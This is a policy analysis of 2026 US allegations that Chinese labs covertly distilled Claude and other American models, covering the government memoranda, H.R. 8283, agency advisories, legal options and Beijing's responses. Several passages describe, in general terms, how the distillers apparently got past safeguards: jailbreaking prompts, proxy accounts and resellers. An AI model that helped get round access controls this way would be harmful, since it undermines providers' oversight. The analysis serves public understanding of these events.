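Anthropic made the September disclosure in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers eight months of attempted misuse of Claude, including Russian espionage. The company said it had disrupted campaigns by seven laboratories based in China, and those it named included Xiaomi.

Anthropic also accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of a different method, in which they passed live conversations with their own customers to Claude and used its replies as training data, according to Jayaprakash. Some of these conversations contained sensitive information. Anthropic also alleged that the companies presented Claude's replies as their own and that the diverted prompts exposed military and government data, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* (2026).

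Requests like these would be harder to recognise by the pattern Anthropic described in February, because real customers ask about many different things in their own words and would not repeat the same structure or concentrate on a few skills. Anthropic must have relied more on account records or on what the conversations contained. If the accusation is true, it is also more serious for the companies' users, who thought they were talking to a Chinese model and may have had their private information sent to an American company.

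In January 2026, users noticed that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 sometimes called itself Claude. Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* treats this as a sign that the model was trained on Anthropic's data. The accusation could offer another explanation, since some of those replies may have come from Claude itself if Moonshot was already passing conversations to it. But the episode is weak evidence, as is DeepSeek V3's tendency to call itself ChatGPT.

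### The claim about Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and said it performed "competitively" with Claude Fable 5, then the most advanced widely available AI model (Gordon, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*). Six days later, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote on X that "we have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable" in developing K3. He called large-scale covert distillation "unacceptable" (Reuters, 2026).

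Kratsios added that Moonshot had built an internal platform to distill American models, and that the platform could switch quickly between methods of access to avoid detection. He did not say how many exchanges there were, when they happened or how the government knew. Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, thanked him publicly, but her reply, as SiliconANGLE quotes it, contained no evidence about K3. Moonshot did not comment, and the Chinese embassy in Washington called the claim "entirely unfounded".

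Many researchers were unconvinced. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that they pointed to the lack of evidence and that some credited K3's own technical innovations. Braden Hancock, a co-founder of the AI company Snorkel AI, thought there had been too little time to collect the data, train a model and release it, because Fable had been publicly available only since 1 July.

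The timing is a little less tight than Hancock suggested. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026) mentions that Fable 5 was restricted on 12 June, about five weeks before K3 came out, which implies that some people could use it before then. Moonshot could also have trained most of K3 earlier and used Fable only near the end, to improve particular skills or grade answers. Hancock's objection is a strong argument against the idea that K3 got most of its ability from Fable, but Kratsios claimed only that Moonshot had distilled Fable for K3's development.

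Nathan Lambert doubted that distillation could have made much difference. He argued that it matters less as Chinese models approach the best American ones and rely more on reinforcement learning. If copying answers were enough, he said, other developers could easily catch up with K3 by training on its output, and they haven't. This is a good reason to think Moonshot did skilled work of its own, but it doesn't rule out some help from Fable.

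Anthropic's September report slightly supports Kratsios's claim. Anthropic wrote in the introduction that one distillation case had involved Fable or a model of its more powerful Mythos class, but it did not name the company there. Its earlier accusation against Moonshot also makes the claim more believable. But the public evidence on K3 is weaker than the February evidence against Moonshot, which at least included a count and a description of how Anthropic had identified the company.

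Anthropic could make the K3 claim easier to test by publishing some of the requests it attributes to Moonshot, along with Fable's answers. Because K3 is open-weight, researchers could then use Rawat and colleagues' method to compare it with Moonshot's earlier models. A clear difference would support Kratsios's claim, but finding none would not clear Moonshot, because it could have used Fable only as a grader.

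## What did the White House accuse China of, and what did Washington do next?

The White House accused organisations in China, but not the Chinese government, of copying American models. Over the next seven months Washington named the companies it suspected, warned other governments about them and offered to help American laboratories defend themselves. There is no public record of it punishing anyone for distillation. Washington's most threatening step for the accused companies was probably a rule on renting chips, which it could adopt without proving that anyone had copied anything.

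### What NSTM-4 says

Kratsios addressed the memorandum of 23 April to the heads of federal departments and agencies. He wrote that foreign entities, "principally based in China", were running industrial-scale campaigns to distil America's frontier models, meaning its most capable ones. In passages quoted by Asia Times, he said these entities used tens of thousands of proxy accounts, which hide who is using a service, and "jailbreaking techniques", prompts designed to get a model past its restrictions. The government calls this adversarial distillation.

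An "entity" could be a start-up, a university or a ministry, so the wording leaves open whether the Chinese state took part. Moolenaar, the House committee chairman, had said that China itself turned to theft. The narrower charge was more convenient three weeks before a summit because Washington could pursue individual companies without accusing the government about to host Trump.

Kratsios conceded that models made this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original", as he wrote, and that legitimate distillation is vital to building open models. He was therefore objecting to concealment, missing permission and unfair competition, and he did not claim that any Chinese company now had a copy of Claude or ChatGPT.

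The memorandum's safety argument is less careful. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, Kratsios wrote that distillation lets foreign actors "deliberately strip security protocols" and undo whatever keeps a model "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking". But a distilled model often loses the original model's safeguards without anyone intending it. The second phrase echoes Trump's July 2025 order on which AI models federal agencies may buy and is hard to test.

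Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* sets out four commitments Kratsios made. The government would tell American AI companies who was distilling their models and how, help the companies coordinate their defences, and work with them on best practices for spotting and stopping the campaigns. It would also "explore" measures to hold foreign actors accountable. Only this fourth commitment concerns punishment, and it doesn't bind the government to take any measures, though Newsday reported the commitments as a vow to crack down. The memorandum named no company, and a science adviser's memorandum can't create an offence or a penalty.

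The State Department was more specific in a private cable on 24 April. According to TechRadar, the cable named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax and asked diplomats to raise "concerns over adversaries' extraction and distillation" with foreign officials. Anthropic had publicly accused the same three companies in February, though the government may also have had evidence of its own.

### The Model Theft bill

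The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), or H.R. 8283, would require officials to identify who is distilling American models and publish their names. Bill Huizenga, a Republican from Michigan, introduced it with Moolenaar. The House Foreign Affairs Committee amended the bill before approving it, so some details of the original text may have changed.

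The original defines a "model extraction attack" as taking a closed model's capabilities, without authorisation, to build or improve another AI model. The querying must also involve getting around access controls, using false credentials, or breaking terms of service that forbid training on the model's outputs. A developer who used a real name and paid full price could therefore still commit an "attack" by breaking those terms.

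The bill's definition of an "entity of concern" is also broad. It includes any foreign person who conducts such an attack, wherever that person lives. A doctoral student in Toronto who trained a small model on Claude's answers, against Anthropic's terms, would fit the definition unless the student was American. American officials would be unlikely to pursue such a case, but the original text does not prevent them from doing so.

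Officials could infer the purpose of the queries from their volume, their coordination, their focus on particular skills, and how their timing matched the development of another model. Anthropic relied on almost exactly these signs in February. The government would not need to show that anyone had trained a model on the answers, which American companies can't observe.

| Deadline after the bill becomes law | What officials must do |
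|---|---|
| 180 days | The State Department and other agencies finish an assessment of who has attacked American models and who sells the fake accounts |
| 210 days | The Commerce Department reports to Congress and publishes advice on detection and defence |
| 210 days | The committee that manages the Entity List votes on whether to add certain attackers |
| Each year for three years | The Commerce Department updates its report |

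The assessment could be the most useful part, because nobody has yet published a credible answer to most of the questions it would cover. Officials would have to estimate how many attacks took place over two years and how much economic and security damage the successful ones did. They would also have to examine how well detection methods work and say whether any foreign government agency had helped.

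The State Department would keep a public "AI Model Extraction Attackers List", but it could not publish a company's confidential information without permission, so the public might not learn why a company was listed. The president could also freeze the listed companies' American assets and forbid Americans to deal with them, using the emergency-powers law behind many of Trump's earlier tariffs. The Supreme Court's ruling against those tariffs left the power to freeze property in place.

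The Entity List vote would cover only attacks that took place after officials finished their assessment, so the committee would not have to vote on the campaigns that prompted the bill. This may be a drafting error or a deliberate second chance for companies that stop. The committee could still list DeepSeek or Moonshot under its existing powers.

The bill had not become law by mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026), an article in a Brown University student magazine, urged Congress to pass it. Unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

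A more modest bill followed in October. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology help companies counter foreign distillation (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

### Help from the intelligence agencies

In June, Trump gave the intelligence agencies a role in protecting American AI models through the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Most of the memorandum concerns how soldiers and spies should adopt AI, but one paragraph deals with protecting models, "including from malicious distillation attacks". It gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the director of national intelligence and the National Security Agency (NSA) 120 days to form partnerships with "willing" companies. The partners could share threat intelligence, test defences together, vet staff and improve data-centre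 security.

NSPM-11 went further than NSTM-4 by giving named agencies a deadline. It also instructed the director of national intelligence to prioritize studying foreign AI that threatens American security or competitiveness, and the State Department to plan how to share the findings with allies. It ordered no action against the distillers, and laboratories could decline the help.

On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory naming six Chinese companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies wrote that distillation was "the core—not merely a supplement" of how these companies developed AI. The table combines details from The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* and CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*.

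| Company | American models it allegedly distilled | When | What it allegedly wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok | Since late 2024 | Training data for agents, question answering and writing |
| Moonshot AI | 18 models, including Claude Fable 5 | Since mid-2025 | Coding, reasoning, data analysis and vision for Kimi K2 and K3 |
| Alibaba | Claude and GPT-5 | Late 2025 | Improvements to its Qwen models |
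| MiniMax | Claude | Not reported | Written-out reasoning and data for reinforcement learning |
| StepFun | Not reported | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Reasoning and coding |
| Z.AI | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus | By mid-2026 | Billions of tokens of output |

The agencies also said the companies hid by sending requests through cloud providers and resellers that removed identifying data, and through "transfer stations", grey-market services that pass on requests from countries where the American companies don't sell.

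The agencies were cautious about Beijing's role, writing that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". CyberScoop summarises their view as tacit encouragement without direction, which is a stronger claim than awareness. Neither the agencies nor CyberScoop said that the government ordered the campaigns, so this part of the accusation had changed only a little since April.

### What evidence the government has published

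The September advisory is the government's fullest public evidence. In NSTM-4, Kratsios said only that the government had information, and in July he claimed on X that Moonshot had distilled Fable 5. The advisory repeats that claim with the backing of three agencies. But neither The Next Web nor CyberScoop mentions any published requests or account records, or any explanation of how the agencies traced the traffic to each company.

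The agencies' agreement with Anthropic and OpenAI may therefore be weaker confirmation than it seems. They can intercept communications and recruit informants, so they may know things that the companies do not. But if they worked mostly from the companies' own logs, the advisory largely repeats the companies' evidence.

According to CyberScoop's summary, DeepSeek used Grok 4, among other models, to make training data for models including R1. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, half a year after R1, so it can't have contributed to the original version. CyberScoop probably conflated several generations of DeepSeek's models.

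The advisory makes a fairer point when it says that DeepSeek's famously low cost figure of about $5.6 million leaves out the data obtained through distillation. DeepSeek's report on V3 said the figure covered only the official training run and excluded earlier research and experiments, including work on data. Readers who took $5.6 million as the full cost of building a leading model were therefore wrong, however DeepSeek obtained its data.

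The claim that distillation is the "core" of Chinese AI development is much harder to accept as it stands. Even ten billion tokens from Z.AI's alleged campaign would be a tiny share of a leading model's pretraining data, so the agencies may have meant the later stages of training. They have published nothing that answers Toner and Lambert's doubts.

### What Washington did and did not punish

The government came close to penalising DeepSeek on other grounds. According to *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military and intelligence* (Collins, 2026), the reason was DeepSeek's help to the Chinese armed forces and intelligence services. In June, Reuters reported that an interagency committee had approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List, but that the administration had held back to avoid friction with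 Beijing. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) and *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026), in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, both relayed the story. The committee had voted in 2025, before NSTM-4 existed.

If the report is right, officials already had an approved penalty for the best-known company accused of distillation but chose to wait for diplomatic reasons. New evidence of copying would not have removed those reasons.

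In July a White House official also accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 with Nvidia chips it was not allowed to have. Stan (2026) reported in *White House* that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed. This charge could matter more legally than the distillation charge, because export-control violations are already crimes.

In November, the Commerce Department did add Megaspeed, a Singapore company, and six others in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to the Entity List, again over chips. It cited a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diverting advanced chips to unauthorised users. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that the rule does not say a diversion had occurred. One of the seven, Speedmatrix, had reportedly run Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre for Alibaba. The listing may therefore have affected Alibaba, which the advisory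 had named, although the published reason did not involve copying.

### The November rule on rented chips

The 19 November licence rule, which limits Chinese companies' use of American chips in foreign data centres, affected their laboratories more directly. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) quotes people familiar with the companies as saying that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power.

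Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, which has roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November. One person said better safeguards against distillation had already delayed it, and the new rule could push it into 2027. In the meantime, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, based on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and said it matched models three or four times as large.

The delay at Z.AI is one of the few public signs of how much a Chinese company depended on answers from American models. It suggests that losing access to those answers can hold up a big model, though the evidence comes from one unnamed person, who said the safeguards were only part of the reason. It also suggests that OpenAI's and Anthropic's own defences had some effect while Washington was still considering penalties.

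The rule's effect on Moonshot is a forecast, and Moonshot would have reasons to give a gloomy one to anyone who might influence the policy. But a laboratory that can't rent enough chips must train its models more slowly or on domestic hardware, whether or not it has ever used Claude.

### Why the companies can't easily sue

American law has no clear rule against training one AI model on another's answers. Copyright is the weakest basis for a lawsuit. It protects only works with a human author, and a model wrote the answers that Moonshot allegedly collected. In 2025 a federal appeals court applied the human-author rule when it upheld the Copyright Office's refusal to register a picture made by an AI system. The terms of service of OpenAI and Anthropic have also assigned any rights in the answers to customers. The companies can claim copyright in their software, but distillation doesn't copy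 it.

Trade-secret law offers a better argument. The Defend Trade Secrets Act protects valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. It forbids obtaining that information through misrepresentation but allows reverse engineering, which a distiller would claim to be doing. A company that sells answers to millions of people can hardly call each answer a secret, but it might claim that the model's hidden reasoning, or its abilities as a whole, are secret. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a federal appeals court held that a company that used a bot to take millions of life-insurance quotes from a competitor's online database could be liable even though the quotes were public. A laboratory could compare that with 13 million exchanges through fake accounts, but no court is known to have applied the idea to a language model.

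The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who enter a computer system without authorisation. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that someone who is entitled to see information does not break this law merely by using the information for a forbidden purpose. Training a competing model on answers from a valid account looks like that kind of misuse. Someone who opens a new account under a false name after a ban is in a weaker position. In 2016 an appeals court ruled against Power Ventures, a company that kept collecting data from Facebook after Facebook told it to stop and blocked its IP address.

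Contract law fits best, since Anthropic's terms plainly forbid training competing models. But whoever accepted those terms may have been a reseller or used a fake identity. Anthropic would have to prove who was behind the account and how much money it had lost. Even if it won, it would have to collect from a company whose assets are mostly in China, where courts have enforced American judgments only occasionally.

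A lawsuit would also let the defendants' lawyers ask for the evidence that Anthropic has kept private, and they might ask how Anthropic obtained its own training data. CyberScoop notes that authors, artists and news organisations are already suing the American laboratories over how they obtained theirs. The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a Washington think tank, concludes that computer-misuse and trade-secret laws are probably not enough against state-affiliated extraction on an industrial scale.

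Sanctions avoid most of these problems. Officials can act on classified information, and they don't have to show that anyone owns a model's answers. They also don't need to allege much, since a risk of future diversion was enough to list Megaspeed. The government doesn't need a Chinese court either, because the order binds American suppliers and banks.

These measures may be easier to impose than to make effective. The Entity List cuts companies off from American goods, but Chinese laboratories already can't buy many of Nvidia's advanced chips. Freezing a company's assets would do more, because it would also bar American investors and cloud companies from dealing with it. Alibaba is listed in New York and sells worldwide, so it has far more to lose from this than Moonshot.

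### Whether the laboratories may work together

Kratsios promised to help companies coordinate, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are competitors, and American antitrust law restricts what competitors may agree on. If Anthropic warns OpenAI about an internet address, the warning makes both companies safer without obviously harming customers. If the three agree never to sell to a certain reseller, the reseller could call it a boycott. A joint plan to hide more of their models' reasoning could look like an agreement to offer a worse product.

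A 2015 law already covers part of this by protecting companies from antitrust liability when they exchange information about cyber threats, but it excludes conduct that "solely involves" breaking consumer terms of service. Distillation may fall outside that exclusion because it also involves fake accounts and evasion of bans, though cautious company lawyers would probably want Congress to confirm this.

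In July, members of both parties introduced a bill that would let AI developers share information about security threats and coordinate their responses, according to the Office of Rep. George Whitesides' *Reps. Whitesides and Latta, Sens. Schiff and Banks Introduce Bipartisan Bill*. Coordinating responses is the more delicate part, because a shared blacklist could lock an innocent customer out of every leading model at once, and the customer might never learn which company had made the mistake.

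The September advisory suggests that providers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them. Experiments with rewritten reasoning suggest that this can work, but it raises a similar worry. The Next Web objects that an ordinary customer flagged by mistake would unknowingly pay for worse answers, and a programmer or medical researcher could act on them.

### How strong the response should be

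Supporters of a stronger response mostly argue that copying is too cheap. FDD Action (2026), a Washington group that lobbies on national security, endorsed H.R. 8283 because it thinks China uses distillation to get around the chip controls, copying closed models instead of training its own. Hansen wants the bill and Entity List sanctions so that the United States has time to develop AI safely. In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, Fedasiuk (2026) wrote that the release of Kimi K3 had squeezed a year of unresolved policy debate into a single news cycle.

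FDD Action is right that closing off distillation would make the chip controls work somewhat better, but it overstates the effect. Distillation saves a company some costly trial and error, but the company still needs chips to train its own model. Closing off distillation would not make up for gaps in the controls themselves.

Hansen's argument depends on what both sides do with the extra time. Slowing Chinese companies would give American laboratories time to be careful, but H.R. 8283 doesn't require them to use it that way.

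Sceptics doubt that penalties would achieve much. If Lambert is right that distillation matters less as Chinese models improve, sanctions would come after the accused companies had gained most of what they could from American models' answers. The companies have also kept finding new ways to get access after bans, and the people who run transfer stations are harder to identify than the laboratories they serve. H.R. 8283 does target those sellers, which is one of its stronger features.

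*美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026) reports that the Center for Data Innovation supports action against large-scale theft but fears that H.R. 8283 would discourage legitimate research. One criticism is that terms of service are private contracts that differ between companies and change often, so a laboratory could in effect alter the grounds for federal sanctions by editing its website. Another is that the public list could be based on the laboratories' accusations, without independent evidence.

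The critics want the bill to cover only deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction. They also want it to explicitly protect open-source and safety research and to require officials to publish a summary of the evidence for each name on the list. The bill's supporters would give up little, since the campaigns that Anthropic described in February all ran through fraudulent accounts.

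## How did China answer the accusations, and does its answer hold up?

Chinese officials first denied the American accusations and later argued mainly that distillation is an ordinary technique that American companies also use. Much of that defence is sound, but it does not address the use of false accounts. The two governments also disagree about how much Chinese laboratories gained from American models' answers. Rough estimates suggest that distillation could have saved them much computing power, but probably not enough to explain their progress by itself.

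### From a short denial to a long defence

On 24 April, a Bloomberg reporter asked Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun about the White House accusation. In a three-sentence answer, he called the claims "groundless" and "deliberate attacks" on China's progress in AI, and urged Washington to stop its "containment", according to the official transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on April 24, 2026* (2026). The word "smear" comes from *China urges US to stop technological coercion* (2026), an account of the same briefing by the state news agency Xinhua.

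The Chinese embassy in Washington opposed "the unjustified suppression of Chinese companies". O'Brien reported that its spokesman, Liu Pengyu, added that China "attaches great importance" to protecting intellectual property. Guo had rejected the charge outright, but Liu's remark implied that Chinese companies had a rule they could break.

Chinese officials made a similar argument in private. At talks in Chengdu in July, US Commerce Department officials warned Chinese regulators that collecting American models' answers could in some cases amount to intellectual property theft. According to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters investigation, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique. A US official said the Chinese side was open to acting against real theft but made no concrete commitment.

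China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) replied at length on 27 July, after Kratsios had accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 and other American officials had raised the possibility of sanctions. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), a spokesperson said the accusations lacked evidence and a legal basis and amounted to a double standard. The spokesperson said Washington was ignoring how soon Chinese models now follow American ones and the fact that some already lead the world. The spokesperson also said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, and that nearly 200 American start-ups had asked Washington not to cut off their access to those models.

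The ministry went further on 9 September, the day after three American agencies named six Chinese companies. It called distillation a neutral technique and accused Washington of defending a monopoly in computing power and data, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies, but offered to discuss AI in talks that Trump and Xi had agreed to hold.

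Scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai had made most of this case on 20 May. Their paper, *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), gives names and examples that the ministry's statements lack, so it is the better version to test.

### Whether the denial fits the defence

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, which translated the July statement, noticed a tension in it. On CSET's reading, MOFCOM flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models while arguing that companies in both countries routinely do this sort of thing.

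Both claims can be true, since a technique can be common even if Moonshot never used it on Claude.

MOFCOM may have denied even less than CSET thought. In CSET's translation, the spokesperson complained that Washington had accused Chinese companies of stealing and of "relying on" distillation. A company could train on some of Claude's answers without relying on them. The English version from the state news agency Xinhua, *China urges U.S. to stop threatening sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026), lacks that phrase, but the spokesperson doesn't plainly say in either version that Moonshot never trained on Claude's answers.

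A denial covering all Chinese companies would be false, because some of their researchers have published accounts of training models on the output of American ones. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for an investigation carried by AsiaOne. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University said they selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Alibaba's own researchers reported in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material for smaller Qwen models.

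These researchers published what they did, so their papers don't confirm the covert campaigns that Anthropic described. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, from the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, describes other Chinese papers that come closer because they focus on distilling in ways that evade detection. It is hard to see why a normal commercial technique would need to evade detection, but a published method doesn't show that DeepSeek or Moonshot used it.

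### Common practice and false accounts

MOFCOM is right that distillation is common. Fudan's scholars cite two early examples, Alpaca and Vicuna. Stanford trained Alpaca on text from OpenAI's GPT models, and the University of California, Berkeley, trained Vicuna on users' conversations with those models.

Another of their examples is weaker. When Cursor launched its coding model Composer 2 in March 2026, it promoted the model as its own work. Developers then found the name of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in the model's responses, and a co-founder admitted that Cursor had built on it. This wasn't distillation, because Cursor had downloaded a model that Moonshot published for anyone to use and had trained it further. Thinking Machines fits MOFCOM's claim better because it trained its model Inkling partly on Kimi K2.5's output, and Sequoia Capital emphasises that the company had a legal way to do so.

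So American companies do learn from Chinese models, and many would suffer if Washington cut off their access. Sequoia cites a report that Qwen's share of new adaptations of open models rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. But Moonshot gave its model away, while Anthropic limits who may use Claude and what they may do with its answers. The fact that others used the same technique on a model they were free to use doesn't excuse a company for getting around those limits.

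Chinese officials have not answered this part of the charge. Mao Ning, another foreign ministry spokesperson, responded to the September advisory by attributing China's AI to self-reliance. The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* points out that she did not address the allegations against each company or the account of how they routed requests. She also did not respond to the claim that they had bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among staff.

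The ministry's legal argument is stronger, at least for distillation itself, though breaking a contract or using a false name can still have legal consequences. American law gives a model's answers very little protection as intellectual property, so the embassy conceded little by stressing respect for intellectual property, and Chinese officials risked little by saying in Chengdu that they were open to acting against its theft.

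Beijing also claims a right to control foreign access to its own companies' technology, and the export controls it proposed in October would cover some large AI models. It therefore can't easily object in principle when Anthropic decides who may use Claude.

### The charge of double standards

American laboratories also trained on work without its owners' consent. Fudan's best example is Anthropic, which several authors sued for allegedly downloading about seven million pirated books. In June 2025 a California court ruled that training on lawfully acquired books might be fair use, but let the claims about pirated copies go ahead. Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement that September. When Anthropic accused the three Chinese laboratories five months later, Elon Musk mocked the company by asking how they dared to "steal the stuff Anthropic stole from human coders".

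The American agencies answer that Chinese companies got past access controls, while American laboratories collected text from the open web. The Next Web accepts the distinction but calls it "narrower" than the agencies' framing suggests. The distinction does not cover pirated books, because their authors had never put those copies online.

American authors could sue Anthropic at home and win a payment, but Anthropic has no comparable way to recover anything from Moonshot. The double-standards charge is more convincing against the US government. The authors had to bring their own case, but when Anthropic complained, intelligence agencies and the Treasury secretary took up the matter, and officials raised the possibility of sanctions.

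Chinese laboratories have little claim to moral superiority either. In *Why Do (Some) Chinese AI Labs Distill?*, the technology writer Kevin Xu (2026) describes visiting most of the leading ones and hearing a researcher say he loved Common Crawl, a huge free collection of web pages. Those pages include work by people who never agreed to its use in training a model. If training without permission is wrong, laboratories that used both Common Crawl and Claude were wrong in both cases.

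American laboratories pay companies such as Scale and Mercor to have experts solve problems and write out their reasoning, which Beren Millidge's *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* calls distilling from humans. Chinese laboratories get similar material from American models because it is much cheaper. Millidge sees no difference in kind between the two practices, but the experts agreed to sell their work for training and Anthropic did not.

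MOFCOM's claim about American motives is only partly convincing. Fudan's scholars argue that a single training run can cost billions of dollars, so a competitor that gets similar abilities cheaply would ruin the return on that investment. This is a good explanation of why the companies complained. The claim that Washington was guarding a monopoly in computing power is less convincing, because for most of 2026 it was willing to sell China H200 chips that Beijing kept out. Even if the companies acted out of self-interest, their accusations could still be true.

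### How much Chinese progress came from distillation

Anthropic said that the Chinese laboratories' rapid progress depended "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. A US official went further, telling Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed and called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

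In written testimony to the House Select Committee on China in April, Kyle Chan, a Brookings specialist in Chinese technology, called the campaigns serious but said they "do not fully explain" Chinese progress. His reasons were that distillation can improve a model only so far and that Chinese laboratories have published real innovations.

China's best evidence is the innovations its companies have published. DeepSeek developed multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs to handle long texts. For Kimi K3, Moonshot changed how information moves through the model and divided much of the model into 896 specialised "experts", of which only 16 work at a time. Moonshot said these changes, together with better training and data, made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 at turning computing power into ability. Moonshot could not have copied these designs from Claude's answers,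 because the answers don't show how Anthropic built Claude.

A laboratory can, however, design its own model and still train it on another model's answers. The 2.5-fold gain came partly from what Moonshot called "refined training and data recipes", which could have involved Claude. DeepSeek's account of V4 is similarly incomplete. It describes ten teacher models, as Asia Times reported, but not the data they were trained on.

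K3's results persuaded several outsiders that Moonshot had done most of the work itself. Nathan Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *Kimi K3* that illicit distillation contributed "at most to a relatively small degree". He estimated that China's lag had shrunk from 6–9 months to 3–5 months. K3 also beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on a coding leaderboard run by the company Arena. Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, told The Information that K3 challenged the idea that Chinese models advance simply by learning from American ones. Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, told DW that much of K3's success came from talent, infrastructure and resources.

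MOFCOM's arguments about short intervals and leading scores rest on results like these, but they prove less than the ministry suggests. A short interval makes it unlikely that Moonshot relied mainly on distilling Fable, but it could still have distilled older models. A high score doesn't rule out distillation either. Lambert noted in February on Interconnects that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Claude Opus, largely because Anthropic had distilled Opus into it so well.

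### An estimate in computing power

In *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), the research group Epoch AI tried to roughly estimate the benefit of distillation. It reported that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.AI combined, and asked how companies that spent so much less could stay close. A better algorithm helps them catch up only if American companies don't adopt it too, and companies in both countries can use each other's published ideas, whereas distillation mostly helps whoever is behind.

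Epoch drew on three kinds of evidence:

- Qwen models that learned from DeepSeek's R1 did as well on an advanced science test as models that had used several times more computing power in pretraining. On a mathematics test the saving was far larger.
- Olmo 3, an American open model, beat the best open models of its size on several tests with a sixth of the training tokens. Its developers used distillation along with other methods, so Epoch treats sixfold as an upper limit for that case.
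- OpenAI's small GPT-5 mini probably has several times fewer parameters than GPT-5, yet people comparing their answers preferred GPT-5 only about 56% of the time.

Epoch called this evidence "patchy". It concluded, without much confidence, that distillation could cut the computing power a company needs severalfold, but probably not tenfold.

A simple calculation shows what that would mean. Savings multiply, so two savings of about 3.2 times each would together close a tenfold gap. The share of the gap that a single saving closes is therefore

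share = log(saving) / log(10)

| Saving from distillation | Remaining gap in computing power | Share of the tenfold gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5 times | 30% |
| 3 times | 3.3 times | 48% |
| 5 times | 2 times | 70% |
| 10 times | None | 100% |

If distillation cut the computing power a Chinese laboratory needed by a factor of three, it would close about half the gap, and Anthropic's "significant part" would be fair. A fivefold saving would support the US official's claim that distillation was the main reason. Moonshot's own 2.5-fold improvement is almost as large as the threefold saving, but it narrows the gap only to the extent that American companies did not make similar gains in the same period.

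These figures describe what a company could save if distillation worked well, and the accused companies may have saved much less. R1 shows its full reasoning, and OpenAI presumably had full access to its own large model when it made the small one. A Chinese lab that buys Claude's answers through a reseller has neither advantage.

It probably had enough data. Lambert assumed that each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, which would give Moonshot and MiniMax 150 to 400 billion between them. By comparison, he and his colleagues used about 20 billion tokens of example answers to train Olmo 3 after pretraining. He thought the Claude data could "meaningfully improve" a model at that stage but did not consider it crucial. He expected DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to have a negligible effect on V4.

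The public evidence fits Just Security's more modest claim that China's apparent efficiency "did not rest on engineering alone", but it does not show that distillation was the main cause.

### Whether Chinese laboratories could do without it

Millidge doubts that losing access to American models would hold Chinese laboratories back much, because China has plenty of experts who could write the initial training data. Xu also expects only a temporary setback, but he found such data scarce. China had no mature industry selling it, and one team he met had tried local suppliers and found the quality poor.

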